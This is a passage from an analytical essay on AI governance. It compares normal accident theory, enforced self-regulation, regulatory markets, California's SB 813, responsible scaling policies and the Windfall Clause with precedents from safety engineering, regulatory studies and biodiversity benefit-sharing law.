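The evidence for reinvention is also mixed. Kroll and colleagues cite works by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), Bostrom (2014) and Dan Hendrycks and co-authors (2021) as examples of the assumption that AI needs entirely new safety concepts. But Hendrycks was using the disaster researchers' risk formula by 2022. "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", which Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had published by 2013, used the older discipline's name but proposed safety engineering for intelligent machines as a new science. Kroll and colleagues also reject the question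 of risk from AI itself, because they think it distracts from how components interact in real systems. That may be a reasonable priority, but it does not answer the people who worry about such risks.

They are more careful about remedies. They write that a company cannot install a safety culture like an operating system, and that an official dissident may change little. They cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited influence on a group when the dissent was not sincere. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers sincerely warned that a cold-weather launch was dangerous but lacked the power to stop it. An AI company that pays people to attack its models before release could have the same problem if those people cannot delay the release.

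### The governance researchers who had read Perrow

The charge of neglecting safety science applies less to early AI governance research. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI point by point. Many AI systems are complex in Perrow's sense, because even their designers cannot fully explain or predict what they do. Operators may not recognise a near miss, and so cannot learn from it. Systems that trade shares or defend computer networks are also tightly coupled, and act too fast for a person to step in.

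Maas also adopted Perrow's point that safeguards can create new risks. Automatic shutdowns and software that monitors other software add parts that can fail unnoticed, and people take more risks when they trust a safeguard. He connected this with the Oxford race model, since rivals in a hurry will deploy systems they have barely tested.

Maas made exceptions for uses such as a program that advises a court on sentences, because the court still decides at its usual pace and someone has time to notice a mistake. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that drafts letters for a clerk is loosely coupled, but becomes much more tightly coupled if it can send the letters and make the payments itself. Perrow's theory therefore predicts more accidents as companies let AI systems act without waiting for approval, even if the models improve. Maas called his own suggestions for preventing such accidents largely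 speculative.

Maas drew on earlier work about autonomous weapons by John Borrie in 2014 and Paul Scharre in 2016, both of whom used normal accident theory. Dafoe then cited Maas and Perrow in his 2018 agenda. Speakers at a 2019 workshop on AI policy recommended *Normal Accidents* as further reading, GeekWire reported. So some people who studied AI governance knew Perrow's work, even though Amodei and colleagues had not cited him. Leveson's more practical methods are harder to find in the early governance work. Dafoe's agenda, for instance, does not set out a control structure for an AI laboratory.

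### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) doubt that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They define the field by its aim, so that research belongs to AI safety if it is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and call this the Safety Conception. The rival Engineering Conception defines the field by method, so that research belongs only to the extent that it applies safety engineering techniques, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and co-authors, who hoped that a shared safety engineering approach would unite researchers who study present harms with those who study extreme risks.

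Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition should explain why existing research belongs together and should help to reduce harm. They argue that the Engineering Conception fails the first test because it excludes Bostrom's argument that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, philosophical work on whose values an AI should follow, and proposals to license the training of very large models. They also fear that a narrow definition would keep useful experts away from policymakers.

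If they are right, Amodei and colleagues did not neglect the textbooks of their own discipline. That defence is weaker than it looks, because researchers who aim to reduce harm have a reason to read anyone who has found out how to reduce it. The Safety Conception therefore gives them more reason to read Leveson.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini may also define safety engineering too narrowly. Leveson's version covers managers, laws and regulators as well as machines. In her terms, a rule requiring developers to hold a licence before training a very large model is a constraint, and the agency that issues the licence is part of the control structure.

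## Which proposals for regulating AI repeated ideas from regulatory studies?

Since the early 1980s, regulatory scholars have designed schemes in which companies write their own safety rules and the government enforces them. Two well-known proposals for AI closely resemble these schemes. Under "regulatory markets", an idea from the early period of AI governance research, companies would buy regulation from private firms licensed by a government. The researchers who proposed this credited the older work. Under a responsible scaling policy, which is company practice rather than academic research, an AI developer sets limits for itself. These policies repeated the older idea that companies write their own rules, but left out the regulator.

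### Rules that companies write for themselves

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, started from the shortage of government inspectors. An American association of securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while in 1969 the government inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside it. Company inspectors could also be more thorough. A single government inspector visited one Australian drug factory for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. The factory's American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week.

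Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, thought companies were often better able than governments to police themselves, but no more willing, which he called "the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation". Managers would act on safety advice that saved money or cost nothing, and sometimes on advice with a small short-term cost, but would commonly ignore anything more expensive. He proposed to fix this in five steps.

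1. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. An agency approves the rules or sends them back, after citizens' groups have commented.
3. The company pays for its own independent inspectors, and the government audits them.
4. The chief inspector must tell the agency whenever managers overrule the inspectors, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
5. The government can punish a company for breaking its own approved rules.

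Braithwaite took another argument for writing rules company by company from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. If a mild rule requires ten equally dirty factories to cut their pollution by 30 per cent and all of them comply, total pollution falls by 30 per cent. If a stricter rule requires a 60 per cent cut but six factories find it cheaper to risk a fine, total pollution falls by only 24 per cent.

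Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version of the article in their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*. The book's best-known idea is a pyramid of penalties, in which regulators begin with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines to taking away a company's licence. Most companies cooperate at the persuasion stage because they know they could eventually lose their licence. To counter capture, in which officials come to favour the industry they oversee, the book proposed letting a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and take companies to court itself.

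In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this kind of rule and examined when it works. A government can tell a company which equipment to use or which results to achieve, or it can require the company to plan. American meat and poultry plants have had to plan since the late 1990s, because inspectors could not detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses. Each plant lists the hazards at every stage of production, finds the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides what to do when production falls outside the limit. The plant needs no approval in advance, but government inspectors can read its records and take samples.

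Coglianese and Lazer concluded that planning rules suit industries where companies differ a lot and where the government has trouble measuring results. They warned that such rules draw officials much further into a company's affairs than ordinary rules do, partly because nobody can say exactly what good management is. Coglianese and Nash (2006) found few empirical studies of the rules' results and little effort to put them together. A year later, Lori Bennear reported that American factories in states with compulsory pollution planning cut their toxic releases more than others did, but that the effect faded after about six years. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec warned of "cosmetic compliance", meaning programmes that impress courts and regulators without changing how anyone behaves.

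### A market in regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) worried that governments could not afford to keep up with AI. Jack Clark worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. They noted that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the main American public funder of computer science had about $6 billion for all the sciences it supports. They proposed letting private investors fund better regulation in the hope of profit.

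Under the proposal, a government would license several private regulators and require every company in an industry to hire one. The proposal's example is delivery drones, whose image-recognition software an attacker can fool with tiny changes to a picture. The government might set a maximum rate of successful attacks, and each private regulator would develop its own methods for keeping its clients below that rate, such as testing them against a secret collection of attacks. Drone companies could choose among regulators and switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and convenience. They would not compete on safety, because a regulator whose clients missed the government's target could lose its licence.

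Clark and Hadfield built on earlier research rather than reinventing it. They cite Braithwaite's article, *Responsive Regulation*, two articles that Coglianese wrote with others and Ernesto Dal Bó's review of research on capture. They say that their model rests on the insight that governments should use an industry's expertise to reach public goals. They add a requirement that companies buy regulatory services from competing regulators.

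Clark and Hadfield do not cite *Management-Based Regulation*, which would have pointed to a weakness in how their plan handles extreme risks. Licensing regulators by results works if bad results are frequent enough to count, as drone attacks might be, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose one regulator's clients run a 1-in-100 chance of a catastrophe each year, and another's run a 1-in-1,000 chance. After ten years, the first group would have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the second a 99 per cent chance. The government would learn almost nothing from the record and would have to judge each regulator's methods, which is the difficult job it had hoped to hand over. Clark and Hadfield also allow for audits and stress tests, so their plan could survive this objection, but it would save the government less work than they hoped.

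They also acknowledge that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there is too little business to keep several regulators competing. The most advanced models come from a handful of companies, so the plan is less suited to extreme risks than to drones. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark stress a different benefit, that private regulators can use industry knowledge to notice problems beyond the few that politicians talk about.

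### How private regulators have performed

Clark and Hadfield tested their idea on earlier cases, two of them failures. Since 1973 American financial regulators have relied on approved credit rating agencies to judge how risky a bond is. The agencies had sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began to charge the bonds' issuers. The regulators had no real power over the quality of the ratings, and a 2006 law barred them from regulating the agencies' methods. In the financial crisis of 2008, whole classes of mortgage securities with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless.

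Competition among the agencies did not help. After mistakes damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its rivals. When Clark and Hadfield wrote, regulators had approved ten agencies, but two dominated, and so many rules depended on those two agencies' ratings that regulators could not credibly threaten to revoke their approval.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the other failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety agency, let Boeing choose and manage the staff who certified its aircraft on the agency's behalf. Government auditors reported in 2015 that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing this work, had reviewed nine of them in a year. Oversight concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of critical safety systems, much as Krawiec would have expected. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in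 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The Boeing case also shows a gap in Braithwaite's scheme, in which company inspectors can appeal to the government when their managers overrule them. According to a 2012 investigation, FAA staff had recommended removing a Boeing administrator from the programme, but FAA managers overruled them. An appeal doesn't help inspectors if the agency sides with the company, which is a strong argument for the independent third party in *Responsive Regulation*.

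Clark and Hadfield found the example of medical devices more encouraging. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one another's approved private auditors, and government officials sit in on some audits to check them. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This suggests the scheme is popular, but Clark and Hadfield say it is too early to judge whether it works. Europe had longer experience with private certifiers that manufacturers choose and pay. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced nearly all its visits, a weakness Braithwaite had described in 1982, and government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

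English lawyers already worked under a system very close to a regulatory market. Since 2007 a government board has approved the bodies that regulate them, and there were nine when Clark and Hadfield wrote. But each body regulates mainly one profession, such as solicitors or barristers, and lawyers must retrain to change profession. Few can switch regulators, so the regulators have little reason to improve. Clark and Hadfield think a better design would have avoided this.

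### California's SB 813

California came close to trying a similar model on AI. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, with each approval lasting three years. If a certified model injured someone, the court would start by presuming that its developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators later replaced the Attorney General with a new commission, then removed the commission (CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026, compares the versions). Governor Newsom signed the final text (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) on 9 September 2026.

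| | Regulatory markets | Early SB 813 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a private body? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | The government | The private body, under a plan the Attorney General approves | The state identifies standards but makes none of them compulsory |
| What can the private body do to a developer? | Fine it or demand changes | Withdraw its certificate | The law gives it no powers |
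| What does a developer gain by taking part? | Permission to operate | A presumption of reasonable care in court | Evidence that a court may consider |

California therefore has a scheme for approving the experts, called independent verification organisations, but does not require developers to use them. Braithwaite's objection to voluntary schemes applies here, because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to ask for an inspection. The law also allows a developer to pay its own verifier at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This condition bars payment for a favourable finding, but a developer can still choose the verifier it expects to be most lenient, which is the practice that corrupted credit ratings.

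The law does impose safeguards that the rating agencies never faced. Verifiers must be free of the developer's control, and the state must write procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest. Officials have until January 2028 to write these rules, so it is too early to test the prediction that oversight will be weak. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

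There is a reasonable case for approving auditors before requiring audits. Several California bills would have required independent audits, but no such requirement had become law, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. Business groups opposing AB 1405 had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". The committee's analyst concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of agreed rules about who may audit and how. But an auditing profession also needs clients, and a law that makes audits voluntary creates few.

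Other legislators have tried to make audits mandatory. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that would require developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. A draft federal bill would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year, which is closer to Clark and Hadfield's plan than California's law is. But the auditors in both bills would mainly check whether developers obey the law, while Clark and Hadfield's regulators would also write the rules.

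### Responsible scaling policies

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, building on an idea from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic openly based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own.

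Anthropic promised to test a model for such capabilities during training each time its effective computing power grew fourfold. At level 3, the company would need security strong enough to stop ordinary criminals from stealing the model, and protections that held up when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. If these safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training until they were. Other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published policies with a similar structure.

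Anthropic's method resembles food safety regulation. The capability threshold works like a minimum cooking temperature, and the pause works like holding back an undercooked batch. But a meat plant must begin by listing every hazard, while Anthropic began with a few that it considered catastrophic. A meat plant is also subject to inspection by government officials who can take samples.

Simeon Campos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, made the first of these points within weeks, when he called the policies "risk management done wrong" in an essay. He compared Anthropic's policy with the international standard for risk management. Under that standard, an organisation should search widely for risks, decide how much risk it will accept, and then reduce the risk below that level. Anthropic defined its thresholds by what a model could do, and had not stated what probability of a disaster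 of a given size it would accept.

Suppose two groups a year attempt a biological attack, and a new model raises each one's chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent. Without safeguards, the model adds 0.08 successful attacks a year. Safeguards that stop 90 per cent of misuse reduce this to 0.008. If society will accept no more than 0.001, the safeguards must stop about 99 per cent. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs safeguards, but it needs a limit on risk to work out how effective they must be.

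Anthropic's defenders can answer that nobody knows those numbers, and that a made-up probability would give false comfort. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a precise figure, but it doesn't address the complaint about searching widely for risks, because such a search requires no probabilities. Campos also objected that the name "responsible scaling" could persuade governments that the problem was under control.

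AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) renewed the criticism. The commentary describes company practice as "evolving in a vacuum" and objects that companies relabel risk assessment as "red-teaming" and "evaluations". It argues that the new names are merely confusing, and that the bigger problem is safeguards that bear little relation to the size of the risk. It draws its remedies from other industries. Banks, for instance, give each type of risk to a named person and have those people meet regularly, and many large companies have both internal and external auditors.

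The charge of relabelling is only partly right. AI companies' evaluations test what a model can do. Risk assessment also covers who would misuse it, how often, and what would stop them, so a company that treats the two as the same has left out part of the work as well as changed the name. "Red-teaming" is itself an old term from military planning and computer security. Anthropic also drew on the biosafety levels, but those come with outside enforcement, since American laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs must register with the government, which inspects them.

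### What happened to the pledge

Braithwaite's theory predicts that a company regulating itself will adopt the cheaper safeguards and drop the promises that would cost it the most. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. This was more cautious than its policy strictly required. Eight days earlier, however, the company had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated thieves among its own staff.

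In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. The company would publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, but it dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

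These changes fit the prediction well, and they also fit the Oxford race model, in which a leader that knows its rivals' strength takes only as much care as its lead allows. They show that a promise no regulator enforces lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. They do not prove that Anthropic would put speed first in a crisis, since a company may still pause without having promised to. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's argument about strict rules applies more strongly to voluntary pledges, since the penalty for abandoning one is mostly embarrassment.

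### Stopgaps until a regulator arrived

The best defence of the scaling policies is that no regulator existed to approve them. Enforced self-regulation needs an agency, and in 2023 no American agency had the job of overseeing the training of large AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that year that the policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Despite its criticism, AI Frontiers also accepts that company practices are needed as a stopgap.

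*Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, written by two Georgetown University researchers and published by the Council on Foreign Relations before the 2024 American election, argued that existing agencies could often regulate AI with the powers they already had. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets safety standards for aircraft whether or not they contain AI. This approach works well for AI in aeroplanes, banks and hospitals, but less well for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a weapon. The paper concedes that some uses of AI may need new laws.

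The prototype did lead to regulation. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. That makes a company's own rules legally binding, as Braithwaite wanted. But the law omits his second step, agency approval, so it gave the state no way to object when Anthropic abandoned its pledge in February 2026.

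By then, AI governance researchers were working directly on the questions that regulatory scholars had asked. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several from the governance group that had begun at Oxford, argued that industry self-regulation was an important first step but would not be enough. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and ways of enforcing the standards, possibly including licences.

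*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Anderljung and others, takes its central question from regulatory studies, namely whether to regulate through specific rules or broad principles. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles last longer, but officials need more skill and money to enforce them. Schuett and colleagues advised governments to start with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up expert staff, adding more specific rules as they learn. Without expert staff, officials would have to rely on developers to judge whether the principles had been met, which is one of the most common routes to regulatory capture.

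## Did plans to share AI's profits miss the lessons of biodiversity law?

Early AI governance researchers also asked who should get the money if AI made one company richer than any company in history. Their best-known answer was the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. By then governments had spent more than 25 years trying, with poor results, to make companies share what they earn from other countries' plants, animals and microbes. Those schemes show several ways a promise to share can fail, although the Windfall Clause does not copy them.

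### A promise to sign early

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, wanted AI companies to sign a binding contract while a windfall still seemed remote. The six of them, including Dafoe, belonged to his centre at Oxford. A company's payment would depend on its yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. They offered this schedule as an illustration:

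| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. In their example, the world produces $268 trillion in 2060 and one company earns $5 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company gives nothing from its first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). It gives $488.12 billion in total, a little under a tenth of its profit.

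They found that no company in history would have reached the 20 per cent band, and that in 2018 only Saudi Aramco made enough profit to owe anything. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since passed the first threshold. It made more than $130 billion after tax in 2025, when 0.1 per cent of world output was about $117 billion, so it would have owed a few hundred million dollars under the clause.

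A company might sign because the cost is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning that $5 trillion in 2060 and owing the same sum every year afterwards. Discounting at 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the most generous American company gave in cash in 2015. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, but the usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.08 billion, or two and a half times that company's gift. A large technology company could still afford this, and they expected it to gain goodwill, easier recruitment and some protection against expropriation. They also argued that American courts would judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as they do with stock options. That cost is much higher once a company can see a windfall coming, so they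 considered the project urgent.

O'Keefe and colleagues left open how to spend the money. Sharing $488 billion a year equally among 10 billion people would give each person about $49 a year, while sharing it among only the poorest tenth would give each of them about $490. They wanted everyone to have some say in that choice, perhaps through elections or international organisations.

### Uranium, oil and sports teams

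O'Keefe and colleagues did look for precedents. They cited Norway, which saves its oil revenue in a fund for future generations, and some American cities that subsidise a sports arena and claim a share of the money if the owner later sells the team for a windfall. They also cited OpenAI, which had recently limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. The oddest precedent is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, but the governor refused because he did not want people to notice how large the profits were.

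The Congo supplied the ore, so that case comes close to the problem biodiversity law addresses, but the chapter on precedents does not mention the connection. A shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), has 50 references, mostly on automation, inequality, philanthropy and corporate law. None is about biodiversity law or the law of the sea. Since 1982, the law of the sea has required wealthier states to share income from some offshore oil, at a rate that rises from 1 to 7 per cent of production.

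Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject for the Oxford group's successor. Their paper, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, widened it from profits to the computing power, data and skilled staff that companies need to build AI, and to access to the finished systems. They drew on nuclear precedents, including the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered countries peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's training. They cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for sharing computers. They also took a warning from climate policy, where many projects to transfer green technology under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism came with restrictive intellectual property terms, which made it hard for poorer countries to adapt what they received.

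### Permission, terms and payment

Before 1992, collectors largely treated wild plants and traditional seeds as free for anyone to take. The Convention on Biological Diversity, signed that year, recognised each country's authority over its genetic resources, meaning biological material in its territory whose genes or chemistry could be useful. The Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014 and now has 142 parties, added rules to make companies comply. The United States has not joined either treaty.

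Lawyers call the resulting system access and benefit-sharing (ABS). Suppose a European drug company wants a soil bacterium from a country with an ABS law.

1. The company tells the national authority what it wants and why, and asks for permission. If it is relying on an Indigenous people's knowledge, it needs their agreement too.
2. The two sides negotiate a contract. The company might pay a fee at the start, a further sum when a drug passes a trial, and a royalty on sales. It might also train local scientists or include them in the research.
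3. The authority issues a permit and records it in an international register.
4. The company keeps the paperwork, because European law requires it to declare that it obtained the material properly.
5. If the bacterium leads to a product, the company pays what it promised.

The company may have to renegotiate if it finds a new use for the bacterium or passes it to a partner. It may also have to repeat the whole process to use an organism from another country.

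### Fifty-four million dollars

In 2026, governments reported for the first time on how the protocol was working. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, reviewed all 103 national reports filed in the first half of the year. Sixty-five countries had ABS laws, but only 22 reported receiving any money. Over an average of eight and a half years, those 22 received about $54 million in total, including $4 million for traditional knowledge.

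India accounts for $35.1 million of that. Costa Rica received $5.3 million, South Africa $4.6 million, Indonesia $2.4 million and Brazil $2.0 million. The 21 countries other than India received an average of roughly $100,000 a year each. India's success may be partly due to its published rates, which are well under 1 per cent of a product's sales and leave less to negotiate.

Covington advises companies on these laws, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a UN biodiversity fund. The totals are probably sound, because the firm reports that the treaty's own secretariat reached substantially similar figures. The lawyers' account of what went wrong calls for more caution, because their estimate of compliance costs comes from the firm's own practice and its clients would benefit from simpler rules. They say a large company typically spends from several hundred thousand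 to several million dollars a year on complying with ABS laws, and a few spend more than $10 million. If the estimate is right, one company's compliance can cost more than the roughly $6.2 million a year that all 22 countries together received, which was the reported total for the whole world.

The totals also leave out benefits that are hard to price, such as training and shared research, and what governments spend on running the system. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025, about 16 per cent of all the money Brazil reported receiving.

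### A sequence can travel without the organism

The ABS system depends on companies needing something they cannot get without permission. Cheap genetic sequencing weakened that need. On 11 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later, without a sample of the virus. A company can do the same with a gene from a frog or a fungus if its sequence is in a public database.

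Fourteen of the 22 countries that have received money extended their ABS laws to sequence data, but a country can hardly check who downloads a file, or prove which of thousands of sequences led to a product. So in 2022 the convention's members agreed to create a single worldwide scheme, and in 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, they set up the Cali Fund. They asked sizeable companies that rely on sequence data to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their turnover, whichever sequences they used. At 1 per cent of profits, a company that made $5.4 billion would pay as much in one year as the 22 countries reported receiving in total.

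Contributions are voluntary, however, and the fund, which is meant to raise at least $1 billion a year, has remained almost empty. Companies had pledged only $10,000 by the end of the next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026, according to the conservation group WWF, cited in Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*. Delegates there confirmed the recommended rates but left several rules for a meeting in Ecuador in 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*.

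Campaigners and company lawyers disagree about why. In Correio do Estado's *Brasil contribui para avanços das ações de proteção da biodiversidade*, An Lambrechts of Greenpeace accuses large corporations of fighting to keep the fund voluntary and then trying to stop it from working. Van Vooren and Gevrenova emphasise legal uncertainty, including whether a company that pays into the fund would still owe money under national laws. Both explanations could be true, since a company that doesn't want to pay has reason to wait for clearer rules.

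### Viruses for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had more success with influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not have afforded. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework under which manufacturers help pay for the laboratory network and promise in advance to supply WHO with part of the vaccine they make during a pandemic. WHO now has claims on more than a tenth of future pandemic influenza vaccine.

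WHO's pandemic influenza framework is the closest relative of the Windfall Clause in the ABS literature. In both, a company agrees in advance to share a large benefit if a rare event ever produces one. The framework was eight years old when O'Keefe and colleagues published their conference paper. It has never been tested in practice, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. But manufacturers did sign, because they needed a steady supply of viruses from WHO's network and could not get one as easily elsewhere.

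WHO's members have struggled to extend the idea to other diseases. Under the Pandemic Agreement of 20 May 2025, a treaty that WHO describes as legally binding, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. But governments have not finished the annex on how countries would share viruses and their sequences in return. In September 2026 they were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and which pathogens to include (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November they renewed their commitment to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

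African governments have proposed a way to regain control of the data. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that countries or regions would keep their samples and sequences, and manufacturers would have to sign one agreement to see the data and another with WHO to share the benefits. This would give poorer countries something to bargain with. It could also slow research in an emergency, since Moderna would have had to sign two contracts before starting its research.

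### What carries over to AI

ABS would have far higher transaction costs for AI. Some of the largest known training datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. If an AI company set aside $1 billion a year for the people who wrote its training data, that would come to about $8 per book. If finding each author and agreeing terms cost $100 per book, the total would be $12.8 billion. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because its formula uses only a company's profit and the size of the world economy.

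Removing the negotiations does not guarantee payments. A 2001 treaty on crop seeds replaced separate deals with one standard contract, under which a seed company pays 0.77 per cent of its sales of a new variety if it restricts others from using the variety for breeding. The treaty came into force in 2004. Its fund received its first payment under the contract in 2018, and it was only about $119,000. Breeding a new variety takes years, but companies could also avoid payment by using seeds from their own collections or by letting others breed from their new varieties.

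O'Keefe and colleagues thought carefully about how companies might evade the clause. A company that moved its profits to a subsidiary would still owe the money, because the contract would cover the whole group. Selling the AI to a company that had not signed would not help either, because the sale price would count as profit. If a system is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds, shareholders keep $1 trillion. If they sold the system for $2 trillion, they would keep only about $670 billion.

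The history of ABS suggests worrying more about companies that legally avoid payment from the start. Drug companies could do this by using old collections, public databases or countries without ABS laws. An AI company could spend its income on data centres and report no profit for years. With $2 trillion in sales and no profit, it would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause but $2 billion at the Cali Fund's turnover rate. O'Keefe and colleagues considered using a company's stock market value instead of profit, which would also cover such a firm. They also worried that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, and suggested that signatories could pay in shares.

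Another risk is that a company will drop its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues had cited OpenAI's cap on investors' returns as a precedent, but it lasted only about six years. The company restructured in October 2025 and dropped the cap, which had made it harder to raise money. Its non-profit foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion, so the public may still gain a great deal.

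In both fields, it is hard to decide who counts as a provider. The San people of southern Africa had long chewed hoodia, a succulent plant, to suppress hunger. A South African research council patented the active ingredient in the 1990s without consulting them. In 2003 the San won a right to 6 per cent of the council's royalties, but Pfizer and later Unilever gave up on the product. Other companies sold hoodia pills without paying the San, and the Nama people said the knowledge was theirs as well.

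Many more people could claim a share of profits from AI than from genetic resources. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit-sharing partly as compensation for the people whose work became training data, but does not settle how to pay them as a model continues to earn money. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal for public data trusts, which would license data to AI developers and receive a share of their revenue. This closely resembles access and benefit-sharing (ABS) and would face the same disputes over ownership.

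Payment is easier to get where someone already has legal ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is almost 28 times the total the 22 countries reported under the Nagoya Protocol. The authors held registered copyrights and could sue in an American court. The settlement was for the pirated copies, because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. Most people whose words are in training data have no such claim.

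### Input or surplus

The comparison with ABS fails because windfall plans would pay people for different reasons. Under ABS, a country is paid because it supplied something, and 81 of the 103 reporting countries received nothing. Under a windfall plan, people would receive a share because they need it, because they lost their jobs to AI, or because they bore some of its risks, as in the compensation principle that Bostrom and colleagues had proposed. People who contributed nothing to AI would have as good a claim as those who built it. Taxes and sovereign wealth funds are therefore better models than ABS, and O'Keefe and colleagues were right to discuss them.

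The people who would benefit from a windfall plan also have nothing to withhold. Indonesia could stop sending virus samples, but poor or unemployed people have no similar way to make an AI company pay. Countries lost much of their bargaining power under ABS when genetic sequences went online, and the Cali Fund now looks a good deal like the Windfall Clause, since it asks successful companies to give away a fixed share of their profits. The fund did not exist in 2020, so O'Keefe and colleagues could not have learned from it.

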